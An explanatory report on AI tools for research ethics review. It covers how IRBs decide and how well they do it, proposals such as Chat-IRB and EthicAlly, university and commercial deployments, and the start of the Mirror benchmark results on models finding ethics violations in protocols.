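# Should AI Systems Review the Ethics of Research on Human Subjects?

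## What does an ethics committee decide, and how well does it do it?

An ethics committee must approve a study on people before it starts. Its members read the protocol, which sets out the study's purpose, methods, participants, risks and safeguards, and the consent form, which tells prospective participants what taking part involves and records their agreement. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and federal agencies oversee about 2,300 of them. Since 2023 researchers have tried language models, AI systems that read and write text, on parts of this work. How good such a system would have to be depends on what the work involves and how well people do it now.

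The American system grew out of a scandal described in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began working with the Tuskegee Institute to record the natural course of syphilis. The study enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until an Associated Press article described their mistreatment in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. It required institutions seeking federal health money for research on people to set up review boards, and it created a commission to work out the ethical principles behind the rules.

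The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles. Respect for persons means honouring people's choices and protecting those with reduced autonomy, such as prisoners. Beneficence means protecting participants from harm and, where risk remains, making the benefits as large and the harms as small as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep recruiting whoever is easiest to reach. A board applies these principles when it examines the consent process, the balance of risk and benefit, and how researchers choose participants.

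### From application to determination

Suppose a university researcher plans an anonymous online survey about how students sleep. The researcher fills in an application, attaches the protocol and the consent text, and proposes a level of review. Office staff then do a pre-review, checking for completeness and obvious problems before any committee member judges the study. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Categories of IRB Review and Approval* describes a typical version, in which staff look for missing documents and signatures, ask whether the project counts as research on human subjects, and verify the proposed level of review. Doubtful cases go to the chair.

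The survey will probably be exempt, meaning that most of the federal rules don't apply to it. Under the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text of the regulations, a survey qualifies if the researcher records the answers so that respondents can't be readily identified, or if disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably expose respondents to prosecution or a lawsuit, or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. A survey that fails both tests can still qualify after a limited review of its privacy protections. Under federal guidance, a person who knows the regulations well and is not the investigator makes the formal decision, called a determination. At CSU Bakersfield, a staff coordinator does this, according to the university's *3 Levels of IRB Review*.

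If the researcher adds a finger-prick blood sample, the study is no longer exempt, but it may still pose only minimal risk. The regulations define this as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A minimal-risk study whose procedures appear on a federal list can go to expedited review. UC San Diego's *Level of Review* explains that "expedited" means a single reviewer may handle the application in place of the full committee, and does not refer to speed. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) reserves disapproval for the full committee.

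If the researcher goes on to test an experimental sleeping drug, the study needs full-board review. A majority of the board's members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to consider the study, and they can approve it, require changes or reject it. If the study goes ahead, the board reviews it again at least once a year while it runs. Expedited studies that fall only under the general federal rules usually don't need this yearly review.

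### What the board must find before it approves

Those general rules are the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow in one version or another. Section 46.111 contains the approval criteria, and under the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* a board must find that a study meets all of them. In plain words:

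- The study exposes participants to no more risk than a sound design requires.
- The risks that remain are reasonable in relation to the benefits participants can expect and the importance of the knowledge.
- The researchers choose participants fairly.
- They will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative, and will document it, unless the board grants a waiver.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
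- Where appropriate, it protects participants' privacy and keeps their data confidential.
- Where some participants are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, it includes extra safeguards for them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar criteria to trials of the products it regulates, regardless of who funds the trials. Its list of people who may need the extra safeguards, reproduced in FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, includes children, prisoners, pregnant women, people with disabilities, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage.

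Some of these criteria are close to matters of fact. A reader can check whether a protocol contains a monitoring plan, but has to judge whether a one-in-five-hundred chance of serious bleeding is reasonable in order to learn if a drug works. Under the Common Rule, boards are also not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as its influence on public policy, among the risks of the research.

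Other countries have similar bodies, usually called a "research ethics committee" or "independent ethics committee", as *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* notes. They too receive a detailed protocol and approve it, reject it or ask for changes. The survey of African committees in *COVID-19 and ethics in action* uses the same three levels of review (exempt, expedited and full-board), except that its definition of expedited review covers harm to communities as well as to participants.

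### How often boards choose the right level

The choice of review level is the most rule-bound decision in the process, so it is a good place to look for plain mistakes. In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) examined 313 protocols that boards had already approved. They used the decision charts of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees boards, to work out which level of review federal criteria called for in each case, then compared it with the level the board had used.

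| Level the board used | Protocols | Agreement with federal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Overall agreement is respectable, at about 92%, but the errors are among the exempt protocols, which get the least scrutiny. Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed review, six by an expedited reviewer and four by the full board. Hall and colleagues point out that running such research without a board's prior approval is serious noncompliance, and conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny. These errors are also hard to catch later, since an exempt study may never reach a committee member.

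Because the sample is only sixty protocols, the true rate of wrongly exempted studies could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 28%, assuming the sample is typical of exempt studies. The comparison also covers only the choice of review level, and a board can choose the right level and then judge the protocol badly.

### The fictitious device

GAO investigators ran an undercover operation to test how well ethics boards judge research. Kutz (2009) described it to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, and a product for women to aid healing after surgery. They assembled the protocol from information on the internet and left parts of it vague. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three independent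 boards, which are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research.

One board approved the study by seven votes to none and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for marketing. The board did not check the FDA's online database, where a quick search would have turned up no such clearance. It treated the claim as a reason to skip a risk assessment, and it never saw any results from the animal studies that the protocol mentioned. It did ask for a consent form that someone at a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

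The other two boards rejected the protocol. One noticed the mention of animal tests and asked for the results. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. One of its members later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or the licence.

Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the investigators chose these three partly because they required less initial paperwork than other boards. The test does show how much boards can disagree, since one voted unanimously for a protocol that another unanimously rejected. A difference in moral outlook is unlikely to explain this, because the approving board relied on a false statement that it could have checked in minutes. It was a mainstream board that had approved protocols for drugs from major pharmaceutical companies, and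 it advertised the speed of its reviews. After the investigation it agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

Lapses in review have harmed participants. Kutz also described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them at the outset. The lead researcher was also at fault, having repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man without a US medical licence.

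### Whether anyone measures the protection

GAO found in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well boards protect people. Both agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations, but compliance doesn't establish whether a board's reviews keep anyone safe. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. OHRP, which had three or four people in its compliance division, averaged seven a year, less than 1% of the boards it oversees.

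Even the workload of boards is uncertain. GAO found that 96 organisations, which ran 301 boards in all, had each reported the same number of protocols for every board they ran. Officials at one organisation said they had added up the protocols of their eight boards and entered the total for each board.

More inspectors would not solve the problem that researchers have no validated measure of how well a board protects people. The sponsor, the institution and the investigators also protect participants, so even when nobody is harmed in a trial, the board's review may have contributed little. While revising the Common Rule, officials considered a central database of adverse events, the medical problems that participants suffer during a study, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters objected that data from such varied studies would not support general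 conclusions. Judging boards by their adverse-event counts would also penalise those that review risky but worthwhile trials.

As substitutes, experts have proposed peer audits of board meetings, surveys of participants, and mock protocols with known ethical problems. Mock protocols are the most useful for comparing reviewers, because whoever writes one knows which problems the reviewers should find. GAO's undercover test was a crude version of this method. Few researchers have studied these substitutes, and few boards use them. GAO recommended that HHS bring interested parties together to find workable measures, and the department agreed. In October 2023, SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting research participants, approved its own recommendation on the GAO report (SACHRP 2023).

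As a result, there is no accepted figure for boards' sensitivity, the share of real problems they detect. Anyone comparing an AI system with a board has to measure the board's performance too.

Changes in who reviews research have made this gap more serious. Independent boards handled 25% of the investigational drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Since 2020, federally funded studies at several US institutions have had to use a single board. A hospital may now depend on a board it does not run and whose quality it cannot judge. Some policymakers also worry that for-profit boards will put the volume of reviews ahead of their quality.

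### Cost and delay

Review is expensive, though estimates vary with the size of the operation. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) collects several. A 2023 report by the main US accrediting body for research protection programmes put IRB budgets between $294,916 and $2,517,398, depending on staff and the number of active studies. One leading academic centre reported that its IRB cost around $4.5 million to run in 2024. A 2003 estimate put the maximum at $770,674 a year, or about $1.4 million in 2025 dollars. The last two figures suggest that costs at the top end have risen faster than inflation, but they come from different institutions and methods, and the $4.5 million figure is from a private communication. These budgets do not include the hours researchers spend preparing applications.

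The most concrete figures on delay come from individual universities. Illinois State University's *IRB Levels of Review* gives an average of about three days for an exempt determination. At CSU Bakersfield, two experienced members review each expedited study, typically in two to three weeks. These figures are the universities' own, and review times may be very different at a large medical centre with hundreds of drug trials. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, noted that European committees faced no legal deadline for clinical studies outside the EU directives on medicines and medical devices.

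Review boards and researchers both contribute to delays. In *Chat-IRB*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) list understaffed offices, unclear requests from boards, complicated law and slow replies from researchers as causes. In their experience, poor applications add to the delay, with missing documents, contradictory details, and technical jargon in material meant for participants. They particularly emphasize the lack of a searchable record of past decisions, which leaves a board to work out again questions it may have settled the year before.

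Review time is still an awkward measure of quality. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, separates a board's administration, which one can judge by efficiency and correctness, from its decisions, for which one must first define quality. Even for administration, Rosenfeld prefers the full spread of review times to an average, because the spread would show whether a board takes longer over complex studies, as one would hope. In the undercover test, the two boards that asked the hard questions were also the ones that would have delayed a real company.

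### Error and legitimate disagreement

Committees that receive the same study often handle it differently. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports how committees handled PARITY, an international study in lower- and middle-income countries. Of the 62 sites with data, 47 required full-board review. Of 60 committees, 44 waived the requirement for participants' consent and 16 refused. Waivers were more common at sites that took part in the study (82%) than at sites that did not (47%), so the committees' decisions may have affected which hospitals the results describe. Some of the variation between committees presumably reflects national law.

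In other cases, committees agree almost completely. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a standardised protocol for an improvement study that was sent to 14 US hospitals, 13 of which conducted their own review. All 14 approved it without revising the protocol or the consent form. This consistency is reassuring, but it also means that 12 of the 13 reviews repeated another board's work without improving either document.

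Some of the differences between committees are due to error. A board makes a mistake if it exempts a study that the regulations require the full board to review, or if it believes a false claim about FDA clearance. More careful members or a better checklist would have corrected either mistake.

Other differences have no such remedy. Two boards can agree on every fact about a trial, including the odds of each side effect, and still disagree about whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that the acceptable level of risk, or the proper way to ask for consent, may depend on the culture, education and economic position of the people in the study. An institution's tolerance for risk matters too. Boards can even differ over what counts as minimal risk, because the definition refers to the harms of daily life without specifying whose life, and daily life is much more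 dangerous in some places than in others.

Local values are a weaker defence of differences between boards when participants in the same trial receive different protection depending on their hospital. The single-board requirement partly settles that argument in favour of uniformity, but it sacrifices local knowledge. Boards also make it hard to tell a principled difference from a mistake. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe boards that give researchers little explanation and keep incomplete records of their deliberations. If a board waives consent for one study, refuses a waiver for a similar one and explains neither decision, an outsider cannot know whether it saw a morally important difference or simply had different members present.

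The regulations determine what level of review a study needs and whether a required safeguard is present, so a researcher can count a reviewer's errors on those questions. But when a reviewer disagrees with a committee's past decision about whether a risk is worth taking, the reviewer may have made a mistake or may have seen something the committee missed, and a researcher can't tell which from the percentage of agreement.

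## Which parts of the review could a language model do?

A language model can produce text for every stage of an ethics review, from a note about a missing signature to a letter of approval. The stages differ in how much judgement is left to the model and how much a person checks its output before it affects a participant. *Chat-IRB*, by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, proposes language models built specially for ethics boards. The first five tasks in the table come from that paper, which leaves the sixth to people.

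| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Application form and attachments | A list of gaps, contradictions and confusing passages | The researcher or office staff |
| Suggesting the level of review | Answers on the form, and the protocol | "Exempt", "expedited" or "full board" | The staff member who routes the study |
| Drafting a preliminary report | The protocol, guidelines and similar past cases | A summary, a list of ethical issues and a tentative weighing of risk and benefit | The assigned reviewer, or the board before it meets |
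| Comparing a proposed decision with precedent | The board's draft decision, its past decisions and its policies | A warning where the draft departs from them | The board, which gives its reasons or reconsiders |
| Advising during deliberation | Members' questions | Answers that cite precedents, guidelines and literature | Members at the meeting |
| Issuing the determination | The whole file | Approval, required changes or disapproval | The researcher, who starts the study or doesn't |

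Missing documents and contradictions are the easiest findings to verify, because whoever receives the list can check the file. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the model misses a problem, a reviewer who reads the file may still notice it.

A language model could also suggest a level of review, but the suggestion "exempt" most needs a second look, because Hall and colleagues found most of the boards' routing errors among exempt protocols. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, reports that Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, counts this task, like the previous one, among the low-risk, high-reward uses of AI. That is too generous to the suggestion "exempt". Suppose the student sleep survey adds a question about illegal drugs and a box for an email address. If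 the model still suggests "exempt" and a busy coordinator agrees, perhaps nobody will examine the survey's privacy protections. If the model wrongly sends a harmless survey to the full board, the mistake only wastes time.

Once the model writes the preliminary report, its output determines what the reviewer sees first. A report on the sleeping-drug trial might list nausea and dependence but leave out that participants will drive home the next morning. The reviewer would have to read the protocol to find that omission.

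When the model compares a decision with precedent, it comments only after the board has formed a view. In an interview about Chat-IRB, one of the paper's authors counted this among the "more substantive" uses and summaries among the "mundane" ones. But timing may matter more to the board's independence than how substantive the task is, because members read a summary before they have thought about the study. The comparison function can also check the protocol a funder approved against the one the researcher submitted and the description in the consent form, which requires very little moral judgement.

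During deliberation, how much a board member delegates to a model depends on the question. A member can ask it to find out whether the board has ever allowed a placebo in an insomnia trial, then use the same chat window to ask for a judgment on whether the placebo is acceptable. Joel Seah, who co-wrote *Chat-IRB*, told Kusterbeck that doctors usually have the training to challenge a diagnostic tool, whereas board members may lack the ethical training to challenge a moral answer. Many boards have no research ethicist or moral philosopher.

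### How Chat-IRB would work

*Chat-IRB* is a design rather than a finished system, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies to test whether it would help. They describe six steps.

A board would begin by collecting its past protocols, consent forms, recruitment advertisements, questions to researchers, decision letters and minutes. It would add its policies, the relevant law and the research literature on ethics review. Someone would then have to curate the collection, checking for bias and confidential material. This would be difficult for many boards because their records are patchy. Boards with poor records would have the least material to train a model on, although they have the most to gain from one.

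Next, the board would choose an existing model that allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of documents. It could use a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, or one it can download and run itself, such as Meta's LLaMA. The choice depends on the model's performance and the institution's computers and rules for sensitive data.

The fine-tuning has two stages. The model first trains on general law, regulations, good practice and published research, and becomes a general model for ethics review. It then trains on one institution's procedures, policies and past decisions. Many institutions could share the general model and pay only for the second stage, an advantage the paper does not dwell on. That would matter to small offices. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American boards have an office of one person.

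The fourth step adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up passages in a chosen document store and bases its answer on them. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a reviewer asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and gives them to the model with the question. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to a narrower job, checking what trial consent forms allow researchers to do with the data later.

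Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights, which changes the vocabulary it uses, the features of a protocol it comments on, and the kind of change it asks for. It doesn't reliably teach the model what a particular document says. Retrieval leaves the weights alone and supplies the document. Suppose a hospital raises its limit on payments to volunteers from $50 to $100. With retrieval, staff replace the old policy in the document store, and the model's next answer can quote the new figure and cite its source. A model that learned the $50 limit in fine-tuning may keep repeating it until someone retrains the model. Retrieval can also fail, because the software searches for text that resembles the question, and an outdated policy left in the store may match as closely as the current one.

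The board would test the system before using it on live applications. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want evaluators to measure its performance on benchmark tasks and to ask staff, members and lawyers whether its output is useful, fair and well reasoned. The evaluators would also compare its recommendations with the board's earlier decisions on similar cases.

The last step continues for as long as the system is in use. Auditors compare the model's first output with the board's final decision, count how often they differ and record why. The board's corrections go back into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the responses people prefer. If reviewers change "expedited" to "full board" whenever a study recruits prisoners, the model should gradually learn to suggest full board review for those studies.

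### Why past decisions are a risky teacher

This training rewards a model for agreeing with the board, even when the board is wrong. Boards in Hall and colleagues' sample wrongly exempted ten studies from review. A model that learned those boards' decisions perfectly would exempt the same ten, and a test against past decisions would count those exemptions as correct. The later audits would probably miss the errors too, because the people correcting the model would be the ones who had made them. Finding the errors would require an outside standard, such as the federal criteria.

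Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that a model trained on a board's past decisions may learn to overlook the interests of a group of people if the board has seldom reviewed research on them. The model also learns poorly from decisions recorded without reasons, because it may connect a refusal to irrelevant features of the study.

The paper's remedies are tests for bias, repeated audits and feedback from a wider range of people. The two-stage design also allows a remedy the paper does not propose. An office could run the same protocol through the model before and after its local training. Any difference in the answers would come from the institution's own history, and a person could then ask whether it reflects a local value or a mistake.

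Training on local decisions is still useful where consistency is the aim. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect that a model might make one board's judgements more consistent over time, but not that it would make different boards agree, least of all about social and behavioural research, where the main risk may be to someone's reputation and is hard to quantify. For such studies they suggest a more modest use, in which the model proposes precautions, such as a meeting place where nobody will see the participant with the researcher, or contact details that friends and family won't recognise as belonging to a study.

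### Advising the researcher before the committee sees the study

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that advises researchers in the social sciences and humanities before they submit anything to a committee. Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research institution in Austria. Austrian law regulates the ethics review of biomedical research but not of social science, so some social scientists who want a review have no committee to ask.

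The researcher selects a field and a country and pastes in the proposal. The website sends these to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, with a long set of instructions, and returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The instructions, which take the place of fine-tuning on past decisions, require the model to check every proposal for matters such as informed consent, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Where relevant, the model also considers principles that biomedical committees may neglect, such as whether participants would rather be credited by name than remain anonymous. The report ends with suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The tool does not accept clinical research, mainly because advising on it without the right qualifications could cause legal trouble in Austria.

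Claude wrote the first version of the instructions. Grohmann speculated that the model might be best at identifying the information it needed, then revised its draft, adding the Nuremberg Code and an instruction to consider effects on marginalised communities.

One of the 25 fictional test proposals came from an orthopaedic surgeon who wanted to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward. The proposal promised that refusing would not affect anyone's care. But according to EthicAlly's report, patients who depend on the surgeon cannot refuse freely, and the study was "unacceptable in its current form". The report recommended that an independent researcher recruit and interview the patients, and that patients have at least 24 to 48 hours to decide.

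EthicAlly's report is very close to the preliminary report in *Chat-IRB*, but it goes to the researcher instead of the committee. The researcher can ignore a bad report, and a committee that never saw it can still review the study. Grohmann argues that advice at this stage reduces the committee's workload without affecting its decision, and objects to *Chat-IRB* on several grounds. A model trained on a committee's decisions may amplify that committee's prejudices, for example against qualitative research. The same proposal may get a slightly different answer on each run, which complicates later audits. The reasoning steps that newer models display, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope reviewers will inspect, do not always match how the model reached its answer.

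Some of this criticism is fair, but Grohmann also cites *Chat-IRB* as an example of proposals to "partially or completely automate" review. *Chat-IRB* leaves final determinations to people, and Grohmann acknowledges elsewhere that nobody has yet suggested complete automation. Moving the tool to an earlier stage doesn't remove every difficulty either. EthicAlly's users are also told to consult a committee, but the tool is partly meant for people who have trouble reaching one, and its report could be the only review their studies get.

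### Tools that write the application

Other systems draft the application itself. *IRB-draft-generator* (Godwin, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, built for inexperienced researchers. At the University of Virginia, Mona Sloane and Chirag Agarwal are developing an open-source chatbot with the Research Protections Office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. According to the university's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation*, the chatbot will guide researchers through the form's questions, discuss research ethics with them, and write protocol text, consent forms and recruitment material.

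The team fine-tunes its models on protocols that researchers donate, and accepts only those that a board has already approved. This is a sensible way to teach the form of a successful application but a poor way to teach what makes a study unacceptable, because the rejected protocols are missing. Unless the donor happens to include them, the models will not see early drafts that a board sent back.

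Drafting tools also change what a board can infer from an application. A careful section on privacy used to be some evidence that the researcher had thought about privacy. A model can now write one for a researcher who hasn't, and it may describe safeguards that nobody on the team intends to carry out. Thomas Harter, who chairs the board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that members had begun to notice protocols that departed from the usual format and had concluded that AI wrote them. The board has since added questions about AI use to its application form. Harter also described a circular trust, older than these tools, in which investigators rely on the board to catch ethical errors and the board relies on investigators for sound science. If a model wrote the protocol, the board may be relying on an investigator who hasn't thought the science through.

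### Where the protocol goes

A protocol may contain an unpublished idea, a company's trade secrets or details that identify participants. A board's minutes also record what members said about a colleague's work. A language model has to receive this text to process it, so an office must know who owns the computers the model runs on and what that owner may do with the data.

An institution that uses a commercial service usually gets a stronger model and has no hardware to maintain, but it loses control of the text. EthicAlly uses a commercial service, and its users must confirm that they have removed personal information about participants and that they understand the proposal will go to servers outside the European Union. According to the site, neither EthicAlly nor Anthropic keeps the proposal after producing the report. Grohmann intends to move to a fully open-source system when the technology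 permits.

If an institution runs the model on its own servers, the text it processes can stay within the institution. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point to smaller open models for this purpose, but say only that they "partially" reduce the confidentiality problem. The institution has to pay for the machines and the people to run them, and may have to accept weaker analysis. Confidential work could also leak between laboratories. If the document store holds every past protocol, a carelessly designed system could reveal one laboratory's unpublished method when another laboratory asks a question. Some of the features in *Chat-IRB* would also risk leaks outside the institution, because the advice during deliberation would draw on web search as well as internal files, and a search query can itself reveal what a confidential study is about.

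Fine-tuning makes the problem harder to undo, because an administrator can delete a file from a document store but cannot simply delete what a model learned from it in training. The Virginia team therefore removes names, institutions and hidden data such as file paths before training, and asks donors not to send classified or proprietary studies. Removing these details protects people's identities better than their ideas, since a distinctive experiment may be recognisable without a name on it. The chatbot also learns nothing from the kinds of study that donors are asked to withhold.

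Universities have different arrangements for protecting what researchers enter into AI tools. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) says that its pre-submission tool is a closed system and that the information users enter does not leave UAB's infrastructure. UW–Madison's review office, in its newsletter *July 2026* (2026), tells study teams to work out how sensitive their data are before putting them into any AI tool. Northeastern University lets researchers use Claude but warns them to choose platforms that won't reuse or claim their intellectual property.

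### What offices are using in 2026

Most of the documented university tools are at the top of the table, and they usually serve the researcher rather than the board. Appalachian State University released one in June 2025. *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* (2025) explains that researchers upload a draft application and receive comments on major inconsistencies, the clarity of their answers and whether the study might be exempt. The board's office still makes every determination. The tool runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models.

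UAB has more tools, though not all of them were in service by the summer of 2026. One drafts protocols and another helps researchers identify the right type of review. A third, called IRBY, reads the application form and every attachment before submission and marks incomplete or unclear sections. In an earlier notice, *Volunteers Needed for User Testing*, UAB invited researchers to try a document review tool with a similar purpose. IRBY is part of a new submission system that UAB still listed as in testing on 10 July 2026, with an estimated launch date of 24 August.

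The clearest evidence that AI is used in reviewing comes from Northeastern University. In December 2025, its post *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) stated that the university's research protection office uses AI daily to help draft feedback and other materials. That feedback is part of a review, even if a person decides what it should say, so Seah's statement to Kusterbeck in November 2025 that boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews was too broad. The post also gives researchers a prompt for checking their own documents against the rules. It warns that this prompt is "especially prone to hallucination", meaning that the model may invent problems or requirements, and tells researchers not to let AI replace human assessment of risk.

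#### A routing experiment in Texas

The most detailed account of a tool for routing applications comes from the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA). Morningstar's conference slides from April 2024, *AI & IRB Administration*, describe an office with three full-time specialists, a half-time coordinator and about 700 submissions a year. In December 2023 the office began working with Microsoft and the firm Infused Innovations to automate entries in the spreadsheet that tracks pending studies and to predict each study's review category.

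The predictions came from conditions that the office's staff wrote by hand. Software combined data from the submission system with an AI scan of the protocol, then applied the conditions. One condition assigned a study to the full board if the researcher had ticked "greater than minimal risk" and either the Common Rule or FDA regulations applied. A rule like this is easy to inspect, but it relies on the researcher for the most important judgement, the level of risk, and will not correct an underestimate.

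After three rounds of revision, the predictions were 69% accurate across five categories, including two of the university's own for studies outside federal rules. Staff found it slow to explain their process to developers, write the conditions and test each version. Morningstar estimated that automatic entries would save between 50 minutes and more than three hours a day, assuming 10 to 20 entries a day. But 700 submissions a year is about three per working day, which would take half an hour at most at five to ten minutes each. The estimate makes sense only if the spreadsheet also tracks amendments and other follow-up paperwork. By April 2024, the university had finished the trial version and was still planning how to put it into use.

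Similar projects elsewhere are also at an early stage. *AI your IRB* (Tecklenburg, 2025) describes how the University of California, San Francisco, and the software company Huron are developing an AI layer for Huron's submission system. It is meant to validate determinations, automate checklists and find gaps in applications for FDA-regulated research. Validating determinations would be closer to the board's own judgement than proofreading is, but the project was a proof of concept in 2025. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first phase of work in Japan on a tool for evaluating clinical research documents. The tool is explicitly not intended for drafting.

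Master's students at the University of Auckland built prototypes with IBM's software at a hackathon. IBM reports that the prototypes sent 95% of test applications to the correct committee and detected known types of error with 85% accuracy. Choosing a committee is a different task from choosing a level of review, where UTA's rules failed, so the 95% figure is not evidence that the prototypes could do the latter. IBM is also reporting on its own product, and only on test applications.

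#### Commercial boards and national bodies

Seah expected for-profit boards to adopt generative AI first, because they can build and deploy it quickly. One of them, Univo IRB, had already launched AI workflows in September 2025, which it credited with "unparalleled speed and quality of administrative tasks" and with leaving people more time for oversight. That same month WCG, a large commercial reviewer, introduced a platform in *Next-Gen IRB Review Is Here* (2025), promising that it would simplify submission and ensure "the highest quality reviews". WCG's later article in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, *Ensuring Quality and Reducing Risk in Ethical Review* (2026), reports quicker data entry, faster review cycles and less handling of documents. A board could save all this time and paperwork and still overlook the same ethical problems as before, or more.

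Advarra, another commercial board, has taken a more cautious public position. Two of its executives co-wrote the paper by Hosseini and colleagues that calls for guidelines on AI in research oversight. One of them, Daniel Eisenman, says in Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) that people must always make the final decisions. Univo likewise presents its AI as support for administrative work.

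National bodies have moved more slowly. NIST's research protections office has agreed to host the Virginia chatbot once it launches, but that tool will serve researchers writing applications. In Britain, the Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethics review of health and social care research, acknowledged in its blog post *AI and the HRA* that it needs to consider how it might use AI in its own reviews. Its later *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2028, includes no AI tool for that purpose. In the plan, the Authority promises clearer expectations for researchers who use AI to write protocols or participant information, and training for committee members who review studies of AI. UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. Using the same tool in every committee could make reviews more consistent,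 but any blind spot in the tool would affect them all.

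## How well do language models find ethical problems in a protocol?

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports probably the most realistic test so far. The team took 100 real, anonymized research applications in which experts had marked the rules each one broke. Three general-purpose models, given only the application, found between 12% and 18% of the violations. A small model that the team had trained on research ethics, and that was also given a list of the rules, found 94%.

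Both figures are about broken rules, but a reviewer has to do more than find those. Suppose the protocol for the sleeping-drug trial states that participants take their last dose at midnight and leave the clinic at seven. Reporting those times is extraction, which means finding what the document states, and anyone can check the answer against the page. Warning that participants may drive home drowsy is issue-spotting, because the protocol doesn't mention driving. Checking that warning takes an expert, or a list of problems that experts drew up beforehand. Deciding whether a taxi fare is enough of a safeguard or whether participants should stay until noon is judgement, and there may be no agreed answer to check it against. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and researchers have tested judgement far less than the other two.

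### A hundred real applications

Mirror is a set of programs built around a model called EthicsLLM. Its developers made EthicsLLM by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model small enough for an institution to run on its own machines. They trained it on about 41,000 research ethics questions with worked answers. Another language model wrote the questions from about 22,000 books, papers, regulations and guidelines. Unlike the proposed Chat-IRB, EthicsLLM doesn't learn from one board's past decisions, so it can't pick up that board's mistakes, but it also can't learn how an experienced board handles a difficult file.

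For minimal-risk studies, the system checks the application against a database of rules. Software splits laws and guidelines into individual rules and stores each one in four parts: when it applies, who has to act, whether the action is required, allowed or forbidden, and what the action is. For example, a rule might require the investigator to obtain a guardian's consent if a study enrols children. The system identifies the type of research and the people involved, then retrieves every rule for that combination. Ding and colleagues chose not to keep only the rules that look most relevant, because they consider a missed obligation worse than an unnecessary check. For each rule, the software gives the model the five most informative passages in the application, and the model returns a verdict, a reason and references to the evidence.

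If the software misclassifies a study, it will check the study against the wrong rules, and the mistake could be hard to see later because the report may still look thorough. Five passages are also weak evidence that a safeguard is missing, since they may not include the sentence that describes it. Ding and colleagues found that the software's most common errors were about when a rule applies, and they had experts correct those entries.

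The team ran the general models twice, first with the application alone and then with Mirror's rules and passages.

| Model | Violations found, alone | Correct flags, alone | Violations found, with rules | Correct flags, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 85% |
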